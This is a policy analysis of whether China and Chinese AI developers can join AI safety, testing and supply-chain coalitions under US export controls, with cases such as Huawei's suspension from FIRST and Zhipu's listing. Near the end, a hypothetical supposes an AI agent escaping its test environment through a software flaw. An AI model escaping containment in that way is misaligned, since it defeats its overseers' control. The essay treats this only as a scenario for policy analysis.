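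Opponents worry most about what China would learn. To test whether a model can help make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, evaluators must work out how to get that help from it. Detailed results can reveal weaknesses in a company's safeguards or show a rival which abilities are worth developing. Members might respond by sharing less with one another. They would also struggle to check whether China was reporting its own problems honestly, although China would have the same difficulty with American companies.

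Much of the disagreement is about whether safety information can be separated from information that is useful to a rival. If it can, members can share the safety information and withhold the rest, as Canada's institute recommends. If good safety work nearly always requires the sensitive details, a group that includes China will either take serious risks or discuss little of importance.

To see the trade-off for incident warnings, suppose ten serious AI incidents occur, three at Chinese developers and seven elsewhere. Without China, the members report 80 per cent of their seven incidents to one another, or 5.6. If China joins and reports only half of its three, the total still rises by 1.5, to 7.1.

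But suppose the other members become more guarded once China joins, and report only 60 per cent of their seven incidents. The total is then 4.2 plus China's 1.5, or 5.7, which is hardly better than before. If they report less than about 59 per cent, including China reduces the number of warnings. The example treats all incidents as equally important, but the three Chinese ones might matter more because the members have few other ways of learning about them.

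Members of a supply-chain pact need enough chips and minerals from reliable sources, but they don't need every supplier to take part. If they require 100 units of a mineral and can produce 120 among themselves, leaving out another producer may raise the price but doesn't leave anyone short. One purpose of Pax Silica is to reduce dependence on China, so admitting China would make little sense. Leaving out Taiwan is more damaging, because the members can't replace its chips.

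| Kind of work | What is lost if China stays out | Main risk if China joins |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Warnings about Chinese systems | False or selective reports, and less openness from others |
| General testing methods | Chinese experience and a shared standard | Small, since much of this is already public |
| Tests of particular models | Results for unreleased Chinese models | Exposure of weaknesses and dangerous techniques |
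| Supply-chain pacts | Chinese supplies | Continued dependence on China |

The case for including China is strongest for incident warnings and general testing methods, which Washington and Beijing have begun to discuss. The objections to including it in joint tests of unreleased models are much more serious. Britain made a similar distinction in 2023, when it included China in the general discussion of risk but not in the session on testing. But excluding China from all testing work seems hard to justify now that the network publishes its guidance.

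Neither the US nor China has ruled out cooperation, but Trump has said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. His opposition would make it difficult to create a treaty body with binding rules even if China were willing to join, while a channel for warnings requires much less from both governments.

Another problem with a wider safety body is that China, once admitted, might limit Taiwan's participation from inside, as it has in the WHO and APEC, particularly if the body decided by consensus. Keeping China out wouldn't guarantee Taiwan a seat, since Taiwan doesn't belong to the network of institutes either. Governments that want both to take part could settle Taiwan's status in writing before China joined, while they still had leverage.

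A channel between Washington and Beijing avoids that dispute because it has no other seats. It also leaves other governments dependent on those two for information. If the two exchanged a warning about a dangerous system, Japan, India or Kazakhstan would learn of it only when Washington or Beijing decided to tell them.

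## Company participation: how governments affect which firms take part

Private companies build most of the world's advanced AI systems, so an arrangement for testing those systems or warning of accidents needs companies as well as governments. A state that objects to a company's membership can use threats or rewards to press the convener to exclude it, as it would if it objected to another state. It can also forbid its own firms to deal with the company. If those firms already belong to the coalition, the convener may exclude the company just to keep them from breaking the law.

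A firm facing a published regulation, backed by heavy fines and possible prison sentences, has much less uncertainty than a partner who must guess whether an objector will carry out a threat. Washington could leave Kazakhstan's membership of both Pax Silica and WAICO unresolved for months, but a company's lawyers can't leave compliance with a legal ban unresolved. The government that imposed the ban may never have considered the coalition.

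The main American tool is the Entity List, on which the Commerce Department puts foreign organisations it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to send them goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence. The rules apply wherever the item goes, so they also bind a Japanese or German company that passes on American technology. A committee of officials from several departments adds organisations by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). A single department can therefore keep a company on the list, much as one member can keep a candidate out of NATO.

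### Huawei and the 5G networks

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, is the best-documented case. From 2018 the United States urged its allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G mobile networks, arguing that Beijing could use the equipment to spy or to cut off service. A phone network isn't a coalition, but many of these allies shared intelligence with the United States, and American officials warned that it might share less with countries that relied on Huawei.

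Britain at first resisted US pressure to exclude Huawei from its 5G networks. In January 2020 it barred the company from the most sensitive parts but let it supply up to 35 per cent of the rest. On 15 May the US Commerce Department restricted Huawei's access to chips made anywhere in the world with American tools or software. On 14 July Britain told its phone companies to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers expected the January and July decisions together to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

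The government gave a technical explanation. Huawei would have to replace its chip suppliers, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubted that it could manage the security risks of the redesigned equipment. The timing supports this account, since Britain had resisted direct American lobbying in January and gave way two months after the chip rule.

Other things had changed besides the rule. In March, 38 Conservative MPs had rebelled over Huawei, and at the end of June China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, which hardened British opinion further. The Observer reported that British officials had privately told Huawei that geopolitics, including pressure from President Trump, played a part. They may have said this to soften the blow, so it doesn't establish how much each reason mattered.

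Germany faced the same American chip rule but did not follow Britain. The US ambassador warned Berlin in 2019 that intelligence sharing might suffer, but Germany did not reach an agreement with its phone companies until July 2024. It gave them until the end of 2026 to remove Chinese components from the core of their networks. The rule made Huawei a riskier supplier for every ally, but each government decided how much risk to accept.

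### The suspension from FIRST

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) is a US-based association whose members warn one another about cyberattacks and help contain them. FIRST was founded in 1990 and grew out of the response to a computer worm, according to Fierce Network. Its members include governments, researchers and companies such as Cisco, Google and Alibaba, according to TechNode (2019).

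The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, and the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) suspended the company that September. The Council on Foreign Relations (2019) explained that it was unclear whether the information members shared could count as a restricted export. FIRST said it regretted the decision and would work with Huawei and the Commerce Department to resolve the problem. No American official is known to have asked FIRST to suspend Huawei. The suspension seems to have been a side effect of a rule written for other purposes.

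A temporary licence issued in May already allowed American firms to tell Huawei about security flaws in Huawei's own products. But FIRST's members discuss attacks on everyone's products, which the licence did not clearly cover. The permission was evidently too narrow to reassure an association that could face penalties for a mistake.

The suspension ended the forum's direct contact with the Huawei engineers who work on equipment used in networks around the world. A member that found an attack on that equipment would have to reach Huawei some other way, and Huawei had no forum in which to warn every manufacturer affected by a shared flaw. TechNode said the suspension could put a vast number of Huawei's users at risk. The size of the loss is unknown because nobody seems to have counted the warnings that arrived late or not at all.

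Other US-based bodies reacted differently to the same listing. The IEEE (2019), an association of engineers that publishes journals and sets standards, at first stopped Huawei's employees from reviewing unpublished papers. It lifted the restriction after consulting the Commerce Department, and its replacement statement (2019) is dated 11 days after the original. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, acknowledged in *Compliance with Recent U.S. Export Regulations* (2019) that it had to obey US law, but Huawei's engineers kept taking part in its work.

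The difference is most likely due to how much each body publishes. The IETF conducts almost all its business in public, and US export rules do not cover published information. FIRST can't publish a warning about an unfixed flaw, because attackers would read it too. Bodies that handle the most sensitive safety information are therefore the most exposed to this kind of exclusion.

### What the standards exemptions repaired

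The listing also disrupted the technical committees where companies agree how their products should work together. American firms could not be sure whether they were allowed to discuss unpublished technology when Huawei was present. The Commerce Department needed four attempts to deal with this uncertainty, which it describes in a rule in the Federal Register (2024).

| Date | Whom American firms could work with | What the permission covered |
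|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Huawei | Temporary permission for work on 5G standards |
| June 2020 | Huawei | Less sensitive technology released in a recognised standards organisation |
| September 2022 | Every company listed under the provision used for Huawei | A wider range of standards work, some software and specified encryption technology |
| July 2024 | All companies and organisations under this family of restrictions | The same items, now outside the export rules altogether when released for standards work |

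The early versions of the exemption failed partly because they covered only Huawei. Other listed companies sat on the same committees, so American firms stopped sharing information there. Some standards bodies also began to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. After the 2022 version, one organisation told the department that its lawyers would probably forbid it to attend any meeting where a listed company might be present. By then the department had listed more than 400 organisations under provisions that the exemption didn't cover.

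The department finally concluded that losing American influence over standards endangered national security more than releasing less sensitive technology to listed companies did. Its view of Huawei had not changed, and Huawei stayed on the list, but it had revised its estimate of how much exclusion harmed American firms. An objecting state may therefore relax a ban when its own companies start to miss meetings, even if it trusts the candidate no more than before.

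The 2024 exemption applies only to work on a standard that is already public or that the participants intend to publish. The technology must also be subject to only light controls, with an exception for certain encryption. Within those limits, the exemption let American companies return to the committees without checking who else was taking part.

The exemption did much less for the kind of exchange that FIRST exists to support. One organisation had complained that the restrictions deprived it of valuable and possibly urgent information about cyber incidents. Another warned that listed companies might keep the flaws they discovered to themselves. Commenters asked the department to cover the sharing of information on emerging problems, even when nobody was writing a standard. The department adopted other suggestions, but the exemption still requires a connection to a standard, which a confidential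 warning about an attack in progress doesn't obviously have.

### Zhipu after the Seoul commitments

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary safety commitments. They promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits set in advance. Zhipu, a Beijing company, was the only signatory from mainland China.

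Eight months later the Commerce Department put Zhipu and nine related companies on the Entity List. According to the Federal Register notice, the companies advance China's military modernisation through AI research. Exporters need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, and the department refuses applications by default. The notice doesn't mention the Seoul commitments.

The listing doesn't cancel Zhipu's signature or stop the company from keeping its promises. Zhipu can still publish a safety plan, test its own models and report the results to anyone. American companies can read its research, download its openly released models and meet its staff. Governments can still invite it to summits.

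The listing prevents American firms from sending Zhipu chips, software or unpublished technical information without a licence, which would seriously limit joint testing. An American evaluator could probably tell Zhipu that its model had failed a test, but explaining an unpublished method for getting round the model's safeguards, whether in a file or in a meeting, might count as an export of technology.

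MLex expected the listing to affect business confidence and cooperation with foreign partners, in *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025). Zhipu replied that it already had all the core technology it needed, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Impact*. Commercially, Zhipu's reply has held up fairly well. In August 2026 an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, citing the Financial Times, named Zhipu's GLM-5.2 among the Chinese models that companies from Silicon Valley to Europe were adopting. But customers can use an open model without exchanging secrets with its developer, so its popularity is little evidence about cooperation on safety.

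### The American objection to the EU's code

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for companies that supply general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that helps these companies show they are meeting those duties. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the law and find another way to show that it does.

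That spring, while independent experts were still drafting the code, the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments to object that it was too burdensome. A person familiar with the letter told Bloomberg that the US also asked the EU to pause the rollout of the whole AI Act until Europe dealt with American concerns (*US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, 2025). The US was objecting to the rules themselves. As far as is known, it did not use the letter to ask any company to stay out, and it did not forbid American firms to sign.

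In August, the first list of signatories to the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI had about 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI (Kroet, 2025). The Commission later listed 21 full signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including all five of those companies and Anthropic. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

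Google said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that it hoped the code would give Europeans access to good AI tools, but worried that the code and the Act would slow development. Microsoft's president had said in July that the company would probably sign, according to Reuters' *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025). xAI said it supported the safety chapter but thought the rest of the code was harmful to innovation and demanded too much on copyright.

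Meta was the only large American developer to refuse publicly. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act (Kroet, July 2025). These complaints resemble Washington's, but Meta hadn't needed Washington to prompt them. In February, two months before the American letter, Kaplan had already said Meta wouldn't sign the version then in circulation (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*).

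Meta's refusal came before the letter, so the letter can't have caused it, though it may have made the refusal easier to maintain when the code changed. Huxiu lists Meta among roughly 190 signatories of a separate EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, in August 2026. This suggests that Meta's refusal had more to do with the contents of the code it rejected than with pleasing the US government.

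An official in the Commission's AI Office told Kroet in May 2025 that American companies had not changed their attitude since Trump took office. The official had an interest in making the code look successful, and the companies had not yet decided whether to sign, but their decisions that summer support the claim. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, the US administration was by August accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Bertuzzi also noted that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. For companies that sell in Europe, those advantages evidently outweighed their own government's disapproval.

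The US government's objection can't be shown to have changed any company's decision on whether to sign the code, but it may have had more effect on the text. Google thought the final version better for innovation than the earlier drafts, and two campaign groups had complained that large technology companies were pressing the Commission to weaken the code. The companies and the US government wanted many of the same changes, so it is hard to say whose pressure worked. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) also noted that many countries were moving away from strict regulation of AI, which gave the Commission another reason for caution.

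No Chinese developer is on the Commission's list. Chinese developers were also absent from the labelling code, where the computer maker Lenovo was the only Chinese company Huxiu could name. According to the article, signing could help Chinese developers sell in Europe, but it might also lead Beijing to restrict exports of their most advanced models. If that is right, Beijing may be more likely than any other government to keep Chinese companies out of European arrangements.

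### The Frontier Model Forum and the Paris Call

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work together on the safety of the most advanced models. Its published criteria require a member to develop and deploy such models, show a strong commitment to safety and contribute to joint work. They include no nationality requirement. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

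No Chinese developer is known to have applied. Several might meet the technical requirement, but the existing members would decide whether a candidate's commitment to safety was strong enough. This is the sort of vague entry rule Davis described. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Every member was then American, so admitting a listed company would have raised the problem FIRST faced in 2019. A Chinese company could foresee this and decide not to apply.

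In November 2026 President Macron brought governments and companies together in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. American companies were evidently free to sign even though their government did not.

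The signatories promised to share information more closely and improve early warning, and the call remains open to others, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). No Chinese developer was among the first ten companies. US export rules would not hinder a listed Chinese developer from signing the declaration, but they would make it difficult for Anthropic or OpenAI to send that developer a detailed warning.

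### The chip rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule to stop companies headquartered in China from getting around export controls by renting American chips in other countries. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide such a company with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit can apply across linked data centres and to access through an intermediary.

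Most safety tests need far less than that, but the limit covers everything the data centre provides to the company. Suppose a Chinese developer already rents the equivalent of 720 chips in Singapore, and a joint test of its new model would need another 50. The total of 770 is over the limit, so the test could require a licence that the developer's ordinary business didn't.

Whether the rule applies also depends on whom the computing is for. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule covers customers that train or provide models for Chinese companies. A safety institute that downloads an open Chinese model and tests it for its own purposes would probably not be working for the developer, though this would be less certain if the developer commissioned the test.

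The same rule removed a separate control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This makes little difference to a company on the Entity List, since sending it unpublished American weights would still need a licence. The rule therefore has a fairly small legal effect on joint safety work. Its political effect may be larger, because China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that week, The Straits Times reported.

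### A listed developer asks to join

Suppose American, European and Japanese companies run a confidential scheme for sharing reports of AI incidents. A Chinese developer with the same Entity List status as Zhipu asks to join. Soon afterwards, an American member discovers that one of its AI agents has escaped from a test environment through a flaw in widely used software. Other developers' agents, including the Chinese developer's, could escape the same way.

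| Contact | Likely position under US export rules | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Members discuss membership and costs with the candidate | Lawful | Nobody hands over technology |
| The candidate reports an incident of its own | Lawful | The listing restricts what it receives, not what it sends |
| The scheme puts a warning on a public website | Lawful | The rules do not cover published information |
| Members and the candidate write a public format for incident reports | Lawful for less sensitive technology | The 2024 standards exemption covers it |
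| The American member says privately that an agent has escaped, and when | Probably lawful | A bare fact is unlikely to count as technology |
| The American member privately sends the attack code or unpublished technical details | Needs a licence | This is unpublished software or technology |
| A Japanese member forwards the American file | Needs a licence | The rules follow American technology abroad |
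| A Japanese member sends its own findings | Usually lawful | They contain no American technology |

The candidate could therefore learn that something had gone wrong but perhaps not how to stop it. An American member could apply for a licence, but the department would presume that it should refuse. Even a successful application usually takes weeks, while an agent could exploit the same flaw within hours.

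A cautious lawyer would probably not rely on the standards exemption to cover the scheme's reports, given how FIRST reacted to a similar uncertainty. The exemption covers applying a published standard, and the scheme might argue that every report in the agreed format does this. But members send the reports to warn others, and the format is incidental.

Another possibility is to make the reports count as published. The department accepts that information can be public even if readers have to pay for membership, as long as anyone interested can join and pass the information on. A scheme on those terms could admit the Chinese developer without a licence, but it would also have to admit anyone who wanted to exploit the flaw before the software's maker had fixed it.

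The scheme would need a new exemption for incident information. This could let members send listed developers the less sensitive technology and software needed to detect, contain or repair an AI incident, while excluding model weights, training methods and instructions for making weapons. To avoid the mistake of 2019, the exemption should cover every listed developer from the start and explicitly include flaws in other companies' products.

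The United States set a partial precedent in August 2020, when Huawei's temporary licence expired but the Commerce Department kept the permission to tell Huawei about certain security flaws in its products. Critics could object that details of an AI incident reveal more than details of a faulty router, because they may show how an American company builds and controls its agents. The exemption could require members to remove anything the recipient doesn't need for the repair, but this would take time during an emergency, and members might disagree about what to remove.

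Without an exemption, the convener could reject the candidate developer or offer it partial participation. A partial participant would submit its own reports but receive only public warnings and bare facts. This arrangement would be lawful, but the developer would have little reason to keep reporting its failures to competitors that couldn't tell it much about theirs.
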